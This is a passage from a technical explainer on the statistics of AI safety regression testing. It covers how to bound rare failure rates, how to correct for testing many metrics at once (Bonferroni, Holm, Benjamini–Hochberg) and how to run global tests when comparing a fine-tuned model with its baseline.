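If a model gives n answers without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n (the rule of three). A perfect score on 500 requests is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6%, which is higher than the baseline's rate in the previous example. This limit is one-sided, so it is slightly lower than the upper end of a two-sided interval. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers without a failure.

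A perfect score is good evidence about common failures but very poor evidence about rare ones. Kaur calculates that, on a benchmark of 520 prompts, a model that fails 0.5% of the time is nearly 14 times as likely to get a perfect score as one that fails 1% of the time. If the two rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, the safer model is only 1.3 times as likely to get one. Fine-tuning could therefore double a failure rate of 0.05%, and the original and fine-tuned models would each probably still score 100%.

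The rule needs an exact count of failures and of independent answers, which published results don't always give. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined how developers report results at or near zero. One result from OpenAI came from repeated attempts at a single task, and one from Anthropic counted tasks on which the model had 30 attempts, so neither number can go straight into the formula. Some reports of 0% give no denominator, and a reported 0% may be rounded down from a higher rate. Two failures in 500 are 0.4%, which rounds to 0%, but the upper limit is then 1.3%, compared with 0.6% for zero failures.

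Repeated answers to the same prompt aren't independent here either, because failures cluster on certain prompts. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) collected three answers per prompt from several models. On average 14.4% of answers were failures, but all three answers were safe for 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model. If every answer had the same chance of failing, all three would be safe for only about 63%. In the extreme case where a model either always or never fails on a given prompt, ten safe answers to each of 100 prompts would only rule out a failure rate above 3%, whereas 1,000 independent safe answers would rule out a rate above 0.3%.

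### What targeted prompts can add

A team can make rare failures more common by choosing harder prompts. Suppose it finds jailbreaks on which the baseline fails 5% of the time, and fine-tuning raises that rate to 11.25%, the same factor of 2.25 as on ordinary requests. About 300 independent answers per model would then be enough, compared with 4,050 for ordinary requests. The equal factor is a big assumption, because fine-tuning could weaken a model against jailbreaks and leave ordinary requests unaffected, or the reverse. The result is therefore best reported as a change in resistance to those jailbreaks.

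The prompts also need to produce clearly different failure rates in riskier and safer models, and a high success rate doesn't guarantee this. Kaur illustrates this with hypothetical attacks. If an attack works 90% of the time on a risky model and 10% on an acceptable one, one failed attempt is as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean answers on a benchmark where the two models' failure rates are 0.1% and 0.05%. If the attack instead works 90% of the time on the risky model and 85% on the acceptable one, five failed attempts are weaker evidence than one failed attempt in the first case.

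A standard test that scores one answer per request can also miss differences that appear when each request is sampled many times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When each model gave one answer at temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B both complied with 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random samples per request, Llama had complied at least once with 74% of them and Qwen with 64%.

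Ten thousand samples per request are expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adjusting its internal activations, and draw answers from that version. Each harmful answer then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to give it:

estimated risk = average of [probability under original model / probability under unsafe version] × [1 if harmful, 0 if not]

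A harmful answer that is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version as from the model being tested counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. With 500 samples, the method can estimate a risk of about one in 10,000. It needs access to the model's internals and measures the risk of one request at a time. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change that risk by orders of magnitude, so a team would still need to test many different requests.

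### What forecasts can add

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how risky the worst prompt in a large deployment will be, using a test that may not have produced any bad behaviour. For each test prompt, they measure p, the probability that it produces the bad behaviour. They convert p to a score, −log(−log p), and plot the highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. According to extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, these points should lie close to a straight line. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate the score that only one prompt in 100,000 would exceed.

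Researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how likely the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 would be to produce an unwanted behaviour. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. That is good accuracy for such a long extrapolation, and it is useful for deciding whether a model is safe to deploy at scale.

However, it is far too imprecise to detect a rise from 0.4% to 0.9%. Jones and colleagues also used pairs of forecasts to predict which of two models would write the more dangerous prompt for the same computing budget. Their predictions were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common answer. Even when the true probabilities differed more than a hundredfold, only 79% of the predictions were right. A comparison between a baseline and its fine-tune might be more accurate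 if some of the errors cancel, but this experiment gives little reason to rely on such a comparison to detect small regressions.

The forecasts also assume that the test and the deployment contain the same kinds of prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that a forecast can be far too low if the test lacks a rare, risky kind of prompt. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply to a real toxic prompt with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that a method based on the model's internal activations mainly overestimates rare events, because it treats features as independent when they are only uncorrelated. If either error is larger for one model than for the other, the difference will look like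 a change in behaviour.

### Why flagged declines are usually too large

Pairing reduces the exaggeration that comes with low power but doesn't remove it. With 500 requests and a 9% flip rate, the refusal test flags only measured declines of at least 2.6 points. If the true decline is 1 point, every flagged measurement is at least 2.6 times the true value. The table shows the averages for several true declines.

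| True decline | Chance of flagging it | Average measured decline when flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 11% | 3.3 points |
| 2 points | 32% | 3.5 points |
| 3 points | 61% | 3.9 points |
| 4 points | 85% | 4.4 points |

A flagged decline of about 3.5 points could easily come from a true decline of 1, 2 or 3. Gelman and Carlin call the average factor by which significant results exceed the true effect the exaggeration ratio. This ratio is 1.12 at 80% power but becomes a problem below 50% power. In Gelman's simulation of a test with 10% power, significant results were on average more than three times the true effect.

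Below about 10% power, significant results also have the wrong sign fairly often, so a team could flag a decline on a metric that had improved. Gelman and Carlin give the example of a study that found attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have daughters, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Other research on sex ratios suggests a true difference well below 1 point. Even if the true difference were 1 point, 19% of significant results from such a study would have the wrong sign, and significant results would exaggerate the difference eightfold on average.

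The exaggeration matters most when a team plans a follow-up. Suppose the true fall in refusal is 2 points and the first test measures it as 3.5. A team that plans the second test around 3.5 points will write about 580 new requests, when it needs about 1,770. The second test will then have only 36% power, and the team will probably conclude that the regression was a false alarm. Gelman and Carlin recommend basing such calculations on outside evidence about the likely size of the effect. For a regression check, the team could use evidence from earlier fine-tunes or the smallest decline it would act on. The second test's estimate of the decline will also be free of this exaggeration, as long as the team reports it whether or not it is significant and doesn't pool it with the first.

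## False alarms when dozens of metrics are tested

If fine-tuning changed nothing, the battery of 40 metrics would still produce two false alarms on average at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%

A harmless fine-tune has a 64% chance of showing at least one apparent regression, so a team that investigates every significant decline would investigate nearly two out of three harmless fine-tunes.

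Statisticians deal with this by controlling errors jointly over a set of tests, called a family. The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm in the family. The false discovery rate is the expected share of flagged metrics that are false alarms, with the share counted as zero when nothing is flagged. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) proposed the second measure partly because familywise control reduces power so much that many researchers ignored the problem altogether.

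### Three corrections applied to ten p-values

Suppose a smaller battery has ten metrics, and the new model scored worse on all of them. The p-values are two-sided, and the one for refusal is the 0.036 from the paired test on 500 requests. The last three columns give each method's p-value threshold at that position in the list.

| Metric | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
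| Sycophancy | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| Truthfulness | 0.0052 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| Social bias | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| Acceptance of correction | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| Needless refusal | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 0.036 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| Privacy | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| Self-harm advice | 0.24 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
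| Medical advice | 0.55 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| Help with fraud | 0.81 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Without any correction, the team would flag the first six metrics.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/10 = 0.005 for every metric. It flags only sycophancy.

Holm's method first compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10. If the p-value is below that threshold, the method compares the next smallest with 0.05/9, then the next with 0.05/8, and so on, stopping at the first one above its threshold. Sycophancy and truthfulness have p-values below their thresholds, but social bias does not, so the method flags two metrics.

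The Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the i-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × i/10. It finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold, then flags that metric and every metric with a smaller p-value. Here the largest is the fifth smallest p-value, for needless refusal (0.024 against 0.025), so the method flags five metrics. One of them is acceptance of correction, even though its p-value of 0.021 is above its own threshold of 0.020.

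None of the three flags refusal of harmful requests, which would have been significant if the team had tested nothing else.

Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate the difference with a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments for heart attacks, treating 15 outcomes as one family. Three are significant under Bonferroni correction. The Benjamini–Hochberg method adds a fourth, the fall in deaths (p = 0.0095). The choice of method matters most when many of the effects are real. *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether models offer help beyond what the user asked for, tested 36 correlations between benchmarks. Without correction, 33 were significant. All 33 remained significant under Benjamini–Hochberg, and 26 did under Holm.

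### What a 5% error rate promises

The Bonferroni correction keeps the familywise error rate, the chance of at least one false alarm, at or below 5%. With m tests, each unchanged metric has at most a 0.05/m chance of a false alarm, and the familywise error rate can't exceed the sum of these chances, however the metrics are related.

Holm's method has the same guarantee as Bonferroni. Suppose m₀ of the m metrics are unchanged. When the method first flags an unchanged metric, it has flagged at most m − m₀ others, so the threshold is at most 0.05/m₀. The chance that any of the m₀ unchanged metrics gets a p-value that low is at most m₀ × 0.05/m₀, or 5%. Holm flags everything that Bonferroni flags and sometimes more, so Bonferroni's main advantage is simplicity, especially for widening confidence intervals.

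Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the false discovery rate at or below 5% if the tests are independent. The exact limit is 5% times the share of metrics that have not changed. If no metric has changed, every flag is false, so the false discovery rate equals the familywise error rate, and the chance of any flag is at most 5%. When many metrics have changed, the method allows some false alarms among the correct flags.

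The 5% is an average over many hypothetical evaluations, including those with no flags, so all the flags in a particular evaluation could be false. Each flagged metric has its own chance of being a false alarm, which is much higher for metrics that barely pass than for those at the top of the list. Suppose each of the ten metrics was equally likely to be unchanged or to have fallen by 2.8 standard errors. The flag on needless refusal would then have about an 8% chance of being false, and the flag on sycophancy about 0.5%.

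### When metrics move together

The errors in a battery are rarely independent. In Anthropic's battery, several dozen metrics came from the same transcripts, so an unrepresentative set of transcripts could lower many scores at once. A judge biased against the new model's style could do the same. The metrics also all come from one fine-tuned model, so they share any effects of its random seed.

Correlation between metrics makes false alarms cluster without changing their average number. If every pair of the 40 metrics had a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one false alarm would fall from 87% to about 57%, but evaluations with any false alarms would have 3.5 on average instead of 2.3. Four declines in the same evaluation may therefore all come from the same chance fluctuation.

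In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. The six pairwise tests produced at least one false alarm 19.2% of the time, compared with 26.5% for independent tests. The Bonferroni correction reduced the rate to 4.2%. This correction is valid however the tests are correlated, but it becomes stricter than necessary when the correlations are strong and positive.

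Benjamini–Hochberg's guarantee depends on the correlations between metrics. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, proved that it holds under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, this means that a worse result on an unchanged metric never makes bad results on the other metrics less likely. For one-sided tests with normally distributed errors, this condition is met if the error on each unchanged metric has a zero or positive correlation with the error on every other metric.

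A safety battery can violate this condition. Suppose the team is judging a training recipe, and one seed produces a model that refuses more requests of every kind. That model will score better than the recipe's average on harmful requests and worse on harmless ones, so the errors in the two scores are negatively correlated.

Benjamini–Hochberg can exceed its nominal false discovery rate when tests are two-sided and their normally distributed errors are correlated. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) gives a counterexample in which the rate exceeds 1.04% at a nominal 1%. Statisticians had believed for about twenty years that the procedure controlled this rate for such tests, whatever the correlations. GPT-5.6 Pro found the proof after about 90 minutes of reasoning.

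Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, showed that the false discovery rate can exceed its nominal level by more than this. At a nominal 5%, the worst-case rate is at least 6.3% for two-sided tests and at least 8.1% for one-sided tests with some negative correlations. Both results come from models built to make the procedure fail, so the rate for an ordinary battery of metrics will probably be lower. Even a rate of 6% or 8% would be a minor problem compared with a badly estimated standard error.

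Benjamini and Yekutieli also give a correction that works under any dependence. It replaces the 5% with

0.05 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m)

which is 1.7% for ten metrics and 1.2% for 40. On the ten p-values above it flags only sycophancy, one fewer than Holm. With 40 metrics, its thresholds are stricter than Bonferroni's for the four smallest p-values. A team that expects only a few regressions and worries about dependence would therefore usually do better with Holm. (E-values, an alternative to p-values, allow false discovery control without the positive-dependence condition.)

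### Using the correlations

Resampling can turn the correlations into extra power. The basic version works like this:

1. Draw a new set of questions from the old one, with replacement, keeping together all the scores that come from the same question or group of questions.
2. For each metric, recompute the change between the models, subtract the change originally measured, and divide by the standard error.
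3. Record the largest result across all the metrics, ignoring signs.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and find the value that 95% of these maxima stay below. Flag every metric whose real change, in standard errors, is above that value.

With 40 independent metrics, the threshold would be about 3.2 standard errors, almost the same as Bonferroni's, and if all the metrics were copies of one another, it would be 1.96. The Romano–Wolf method adds Holm's idea of repeating the calculation on the remaining metrics after each round of flags. Westfall–Young is similar but can swap the two models' scores at random instead of redrawing questions. Resampling doesn't help when the metrics use entirely separate questions, because their resampled scores are uncorrelated.

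Arawjo compared these methods in simulations for the evalstats software library, with 3 to 20 models and 15 to 1,000 questions. The table gives results for pass-or-fail scores. The false-alarm columns show how often a method found any difference between identical models. Power is the share of simulations in which the best model differed significantly from every other model, averaged over all test sizes.

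| Method | False alarms, 15 questions | 50 questions | 100 questions | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.2% | 1.8% | 2.6% | 21.0% |
| Holm | 0.2% | 1.8% | 2.6% | 21.9% |
| Romano–Wolf | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 22.8% |
| Westfall–Young | 1.8% | 6.9% | 4.9% | 22.9% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 0.3% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 26.0% |

The familywise methods differ by less than two percentage points in power, so adding questions helps more than switching to a more sophisticated correction. Benjamini–Hochberg detects more regressions because it controls only the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged metrics that are false alarms. Its false-alarm rates look low here because the models were identical, which is the one case where it also controls the familywise error rate.

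With 15 questions, Bonferroni and Holm are far stricter than they need to be, because the p-values can take only a few widely spaced values. Large tests with few flips have the same problem. At Bonferroni's threshold for 40 metrics, an exact two-sided McNemar test needs at least 11 flips, all in the same direction, to flag a change.

Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf procedure for tests with at least 30 questions, unless any model has fewer than five instances of the rarer outcome. Romano–Wolf can then raise too many false alarms, so it is unsuitable for many safety metrics with scores near 0 or 100%. In those cases and for smaller tests, Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure, which improves on Holm's by using logical links between comparisons. For example, if models A and B are equal and B and C are equal, then A and C must be too. Separate metrics have no such links, since an unchanged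 refusal rate doesn't show whether sycophancy has changed. Shaffer's procedure is therefore identical to Holm's for a battery that compares one new model with one baseline.

### Errors that no correction removes

Every correction assumes that the individual p-values are right. If they leave out a source of variation, dividing the threshold by 40 reduces false alarms much less than it should.

In the refusal example, the paired standard error was 1.3 points, or 2.0 points with seed variation included. If a team tests 40 metrics like this one with a Bonferroni correction, but uses the smaller standard error to judge a training recipe, each unchanged metric has a 3.1% chance of a false alarm instead of 0.125%. If the metrics' errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 72%, not the 5% the team expects.

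Judge bias is worse, because the false decline it produces will be significant at any threshold if the test is large enough. The bias may affect dozens of metrics at once, and Benjamini–Hochberg will then loosen its thresholds, because the small p-values look like evidence of many real changes.

### The price in power

A stricter significance level raises the number of questions needed. As Kotawala points out, the corrected level goes straight into the sample-size formula. For a two-sided test with 80% power, the number of questions is proportional to (z + 0.84)², where z is the threshold in standard errors. One test at the 5% level has z = 1.96. Bonferroni over 40 tests uses a level of 0.00125, which has z = 3.23. The ratio is

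(3.23 + 0.84)² / (1.96 + 0.84)² = 2.11

so each metric needs slightly more than twice as many questions. The table applies this to the refusal metric, with its flip rate of 9%.

| Tests in the family | Questions needed to detect a 3-point fall | Minimum detectable effect with 500 questions | Power to detect a 3-point fall with 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 785 | 3.8 points | 61% |
| 5 | 1,170 | 4.6 points | 37% |
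| 10 | 1,330 | 4.9 points | 28% |
| 20 | 1,490 | 5.2 points | 22% |
| 40 | 1,660 | 5.5 points | 16% |
| 100 | 1,870 | 5.8 points | 11% |

The number of questions needed per metric rises fastest with the first few extra tests. Going from one test to ten adds 545 questions per metric, while going from 40 to 100 adds only about 210. A team that already has 40 metrics therefore loses little power on each by adding a few more, although the new metrics need questions of their own. But if the team keeps using 500 questions per metric, it has only a one-in-six chance of flagging a 3-point fall in refusal.

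The extra sample size that Benjamini–Hochberg requires depends on how many metrics have really changed. If the method flags ten of the 40, its threshold is 0.0125 and the sample-size multiplier is about 1.4. If only one metric has regressed, that metric usually has to meet Bonferroni's threshold.

### Which tests belong in one family

A team with eight safety domains and five metrics in each could treat them as one family of 40 or as eight families of five. With eight independent families, each held to a 5% familywise error rate, the chance of at least one false alarm across the 40 metrics could reach 34%. Separate families also make each test more powerful, so the choice can affect which regressions the team reports.

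Benjamini and Yekutieli discuss a dispute over a 1979 study of children exposed to low levels of lead. The study compared 35 outcomes, which fell into three groups: teachers' ratings, intelligence scores, and tests of verbal processing and reaction time. Critics argued that it should have corrected for all 35 together. With a familywise method close to Holm's, six harmful effects are significant after correcting within each group, but only two after correcting for all 35 together. With Benjamini–Hochberg, nine are significant either way.

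An advantage of controlling the false discovery rate is that the rate stays stable when families of metrics are combined. If it is 5% in each family, it is also about 5% across all of them, provided that the families are large and each includes at least one metric that changed. Families of five may be too small for this.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, corrected for multiple comparisons across all their tests as one family. They trained small models with a reward that needs no correct answers, and in the main experiment the share of answers that flipped under user pressure fell from 23% to 4%. Of the paper's 166 tests, 77 remain significant after Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 5%. The largest p-value among those 77 is 0.0228, just under the threshold of 0.05 × 77/166 = 0.0232. Mytsyk and colleagues argue that the false discovery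 rate is a property of the whole set of comparisons in a paper, and that tests with shared questions and a shared starting model are probably positively dependent.

One large family is a sensible choice here and makes it harder to pick a convenient grouping after seeing the results. But the 166 tests have limits that the correction can't fix. They were all one-sided and tested only for improvement, so when one version of the reward raised sycophancy by 24 points and lowered accuracy by 29, neither test could flag the change. Under a different prompt, the same model counted as significantly less sycophantic because it had collapsed into giving one answer to everything and so never switched answers. Each experiment also had only one training run, so the p-values don't account for variation between seeds.

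With Benjamini–Hochberg, whether a metric is flagged also depends on the other metrics in the family, even if its own data stay the same. Refusal, with a p-value of 0.036, wasn't flagged in the list of ten. If we add ten capability metrics that have obviously changed, all with p-values below 0.001, refusal moves to 16th place out of 20 and its threshold rises to 0.04, so the method now flags it. If the ten added metrics are clearly unchanged instead, only sycophancy remains flagged.

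In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of a sycophancy benchmark, the significance of one headline result depended on how the tests were grouped. After Holm's correction, the result was significant when the family contained one primary test per model for each of the two flaws under study, but not when it contained every contrast in the paper. The paper argues for the narrower family because the wider one counts a replication as a new test and gives robustness checks the same weight as the main claims. The argument is reasonable, but the result is borderline, and readers know this only because the paper reports several groupings.

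*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* defines a family as the tests among which one could have chosen a winner. A hypothesis fixed in advance, with its own measurement, doesn't belong to the family. For a regression check, this definition favours grouping all metrics that can trigger the same response into one family. If a decline in any of 40 metrics would start an investigation, all 40 belong together. Sub-metrics that the team looks at only to locate a confirmed decline can form a separate family.

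The team should write down which tests it will run before it sees the results. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) illustrates the problems a vaguer plan can cause. Its registered plan specified Holm's method, but the original analysis code omitted the correction. An earlier version of the paper then applied it to 16 tests, which included secondary replications but left out one of the registered hypotheses. The registered plan implies five tests, though even that count is a judgement, because the plan didn't say whether one hypothesis counted once or once per dataset.

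Metrics in the same family needn't have equal thresholds. The Bonferroni argument works for any split of the 5%, as long as the parts add up to 5% and the team fixes them in advance. Suppose five critical metrics share half of the 5%, at 0.5% each, and the other 35 share the rest, at about 0.07% each. The critical metrics then need 1.7 times as many questions as a single test, instead of 2.11 times, and the others need about 2.3 times as many.

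### Whether to correct safety alarms at all

These corrections come mostly from fields where a false discovery is the main danger, such as trials of new drugs. In a regression check, the null hypothesis is that the new model is no worse, so a correction makes real regressions more likely to be missed. Perversely, testing more behaviours also makes it harder to flag a regression in any one of them.

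Suppose five of the 40 metrics have really fallen by 3 points, each measured on 500 questions with a flip rate of 9%. The table gives the average results.

| | Regressions missed | False regressions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Bonferroni | 4.2 | 0.02 |

Bonferroni avoids less than one false alarm, but the team misses two more real regressions. This would be a bad trade even if the two errors were equally harmful, and missing a fall in refusal may do far more harm than spending a few days on an investigation. If only one metric had regressed, Bonferroni would avoid about two false alarms for each regression missed, which is still a bad trade if a miss is more than about twice as harmful as a false alarm.

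However, staff need to be able to trust an alarm. If two out of three harmless fine-tunes set one off, staff will get used to explaining declines away and may dismiss a real one. Without a rule fixed in advance, a developer under pressure to release can also choose which declines to call noise. Benjamini and Hochberg make a related point about screening, where too many false leads overload the follow-up work.

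This is a good argument for having a rule, but a weak one for a 5% familywise error rate. Benjamini and Hochberg think familywise control is necessary mainly when one false alarm would make the overall conclusion wrong. That is the case when any single flag blocks the release, but not when a flag only leads to more testing. For screening, Benjamini and Yekutieli accept a false discovery rate above the usual 5%. With a false discovery rate of 20%, the chance of catching each of the five regressions in the example would be a little over 40%, compared with 16% under Bonferroni, and on average no more than one flag in five would be false.

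The team can then retest the flagged metrics on new questions. Because the new data weren't used to choose those metrics, the team has to correct only for the number retested. With four flagged metrics, the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.0125 instead of 0.00125.

A lenient first screen still treats a metric as unchanged until the data show otherwise. In a non-inferiority test, the developer must instead show that any decline is tolerably small. These tests need a different correction because the error to guard against is passing a model that has become worse.

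## One test or one score for the whole battery

Corrections for multiple testing help a team decide which metrics have regressed. A team that first wants to know whether any metric has regressed can test the global null hypothesis, which *Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026) defines as the hypothesis that all the individual null hypotheses are true. This test gives one p-value, so it needs no correction, but a significant result doesn't identify which metrics regressed.

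A global test can be significant even if no single metric is. Suppose ten metrics, measured on separate questions, all got slightly worse, each with a one-sided p-value of 0.15. A team testing them one by one would flag none. But ten mildly bad results out of ten are unlikely if nothing has changed, and Fisher's method, one of the tests below, gives a combined p-value of 0.009.

### Three ways to combine the results

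Kübler and colleagues propose three global tests, all based on McNemar's test. For each metric, b is the number of questions that only the baseline passes, and c is the number that only the new model passes.

The pooled test adds up b and c over all the metrics and runs the one-sided McNemar test on the totals. A metric with 5,000 questions therefore counts ten times as much as one with 500, and gains on one metric cancel losses on another.

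The largest-drop test measures each metric's decline in standard errors,

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and keeps only the largest. To get the p-value, a computer tosses b + c fair coins for each metric, finds the largest z, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of rounds in which chance produced a z at least as large as the real one. This is nearly the same as comparing the smallest p-value in the battery with Bonferroni's threshold, so in practice this test does point to a metric.

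Fisher's method starts from the one-sided p-values of the m metrics and calculates

X = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₘ)

If nothing has changed, each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each term −2 ln p then follows a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, and the sum of the m terms, X, follows one with 2m degrees of freedom. Ten p-values of 0.15 give X = 37.9, and the chance of a value at least that high with 20 degrees of freedom is 0.009.

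The table shows each test's approximate power at the 5% level in a battery of 40 metrics, each with its own 500 questions and a 9% flip rate.

| What got worse | Pooled | Largest drop | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 metrics, by 1 point | over 99% | 37% | 99% |
| Five metrics, by 3 points | 55% | 72% | 83% |
| One metric, by 6 points | 17% | 93% | 53% |

The pooled test is best at detecting damage spread evenly over the battery and very poor at detecting damage to a single metric. The largest-drop test is the reverse, and Fisher's method does reasonably well on all three patterns. Kübler and colleagues found the same ordering in simulations with up to 20 tasks. *An omnibus test for the global null hypothesis* (2017) argues more generally that tests which add up evidence suit many small effects, while tests based on the most extreme results suit a few large ones.

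A team rarely knows the pattern in advance, so Kübler and colleagues run all three tests and flag the model if any p-value is below 5%. This could raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 15%, although the rate was usually lower in their simulations. A team that wants to guarantee a 5% rate can use a threshold of 1.7% for each test.

Teams that use the Benjamini–Hochberg method already have a global test, because the method flags at least one metric exactly when Simes' test, a standard global test, is significant. Hemerik considers Simes' test usually valid in practice, even when the p-values are dependent.

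### When metrics share questions

Fisher's method requires independent p-values, and those from metrics scored on the same transcripts aren't independent. In the extreme case, the ten p-values of 0.15 are ten copies of one result. Fisher's method would still give 0.009, although the evidence amounts to a single p-value of 0.15. If nothing had changed, ten copies would give a false alarm 21% of the time. With 40 metrics and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the false-alarm rate would be about 28%.

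The pooled test has a similar fault, because one transcript that scores badly by chance counts several times. The largest-drop test is safer because it tends to become too strict when metrics are positively correlated, as the Bonferroni correction does.

The *Cauchy combination test* (2018) combines p-values into one while allowing for dependence between them. It converts each p-value to tan((0.5 − p)π), averages the results and converts the average back to a p-value. Ten p-values of 0.15 give a combined p-value of 0.15, which is right if the metrics are ten copies of the same one but ignores the additional evidence if they are independent. The few smallest p-values dominate the average, so the test is better at detecting damage concentrated in a few metrics than a slight decline across all of them.

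Another remedy is to repeatedly swap the two models' scores at random, as the Westfall–Young method can, keeping all the scores from one transcript together. The team then calculates the p-value for Fisher's statistic from these reshuffled scores instead of from the chi-squared distribution.

Random swaps also work for scores that aren't pass or fail, so they preserve information that converting to pass or fail would lose. Kübler and colleagues scored one compressed model's answers by how closely they matched reference answers. The swap test gave a p-value of 0.0014 on these scores and 0.047 after they were converted to passes and fails.

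### Detecting a decline of 0.3 points

Kübler and colleagues at Amazon tried the three tests on models that had been compressed, mostly by storing numbers with fewer bits. They used six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total, from 541 on following instructions to 12,032 on general knowledge. For the largest model, they left out one benchmark because of a scoring fault, reducing the total to 20,282 questions.

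They first ran Llama 3.1 8B with four changes that should make no difference in theory: repeating the run, using different software, using one chip instead of eight, and using an older type of chip. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the scores still flipped, and accuracy on some benchmarks moved by more than half a point. None of the 12 p-values was below 0.5.

The table gives some of the results for compressed models. A negative decline is a gain.

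| Compressed version | Flip rate | Decline, in points | Pooled p | Largest-drop p | Fisher p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, 8-bit floating-point numbers | 8.7% | −0.04 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit weights only | 4.5% | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit attention | 9.0% | 0.79 | 0.00002 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit integers | 4.2% | 0.61 | 0.00001 | 0.00004 | 0.0002 |
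| Llama 70B, 8-bit attention | 4.2% | 0.29 | 0.025 | 0.046 | 0.076 |

In the second row, the decline is concentrated in a set of 1,192 hard science questions. The compressed model failed 17 that the original had passed, and passed only 4 that the original had failed. The pooled test over all 25,282 questions did not detect this decline, but the other two tests did.

The last row is the paper's headline result, a decline of 0.3 points that the tests detect as significant. The evidence for it is rather weak, because its smallest p-value is 0.025, above the stricter threshold of 0.017, and Kübler and colleagues tested 13 compressed versions. If none of the 13 had really declined, the pooled test would still give at least one of them a p-value that low about 28% of the time. The evidence for the decline of 0.61 points is much stronger, and even that decline is smaller than most teams could hope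 to detect.

They also compared their tests with two fixed rules from earlier work. One treats a model as degraded if its accuracy falls by more than 2 points, the other if at least 5% of its answers flip. The 2-point rule would miss every decline in the table. The flip rule would flag the first model, even though its 1,106 gains outnumbered its 1,095 losses, and would miss the 70B model, which declined by 0.61 points.

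A fixed threshold also gives different false-alarm rates for metrics with different numbers of questions. With a flip rate of 9%, an unchanged metric would appear to fall by more than 2 points about 25% of the time on 100 questions and 7% of the time on 500. On 12,000 questions this would almost never happen, but a 2-point threshold would miss a real 1-point decline, even though that is nearly four standard errors.

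### Why fine-tuned models are a harder case

Fine-tuning is meant to change a model's answers, whereas a compressed model is an approximate copy of the original and usually gives the same ones. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after further training on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, and subtracted the flips expected from guessing. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on a small set of reasoning examples went from right to wrong on 7.7% of questions and from wrong to right on 9.1%. Together, these flips are four times the rate for the 70B model in the last row of the table, so detecting the same decline would take four times as many questions. On 20,282 questions, the pooled test's minimum detectable effect would be about 0.7 points instead of 0.36.

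Part of this difference is answer noise, because Harmon and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 0.6, while Kübler and colleagues mostly used temperature zero. Both sides also have exceptions. INTELLECT-2, which was trained further by reinforcement learning, lost 1.3% and gained 1.4%, and a Llama model compressed by removing half of its weights in a fixed pattern had a flip rate of 21%.

Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by removing questions that rarely flip. They ran the original 8B model ten times with slight randomness, and 5,604 of the 12,032 general-knowledge questions never flipped. Removing stable questions cut the test nearly in half but kept 86% to 89% of the flips caused by two kinds of compression. This would be risky for a fine-tuned model, because it would remove harmful requests that the baseline refuses all ten times, and those are the requests on which a newly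 compliant model would do the most damage.

### What an average hides

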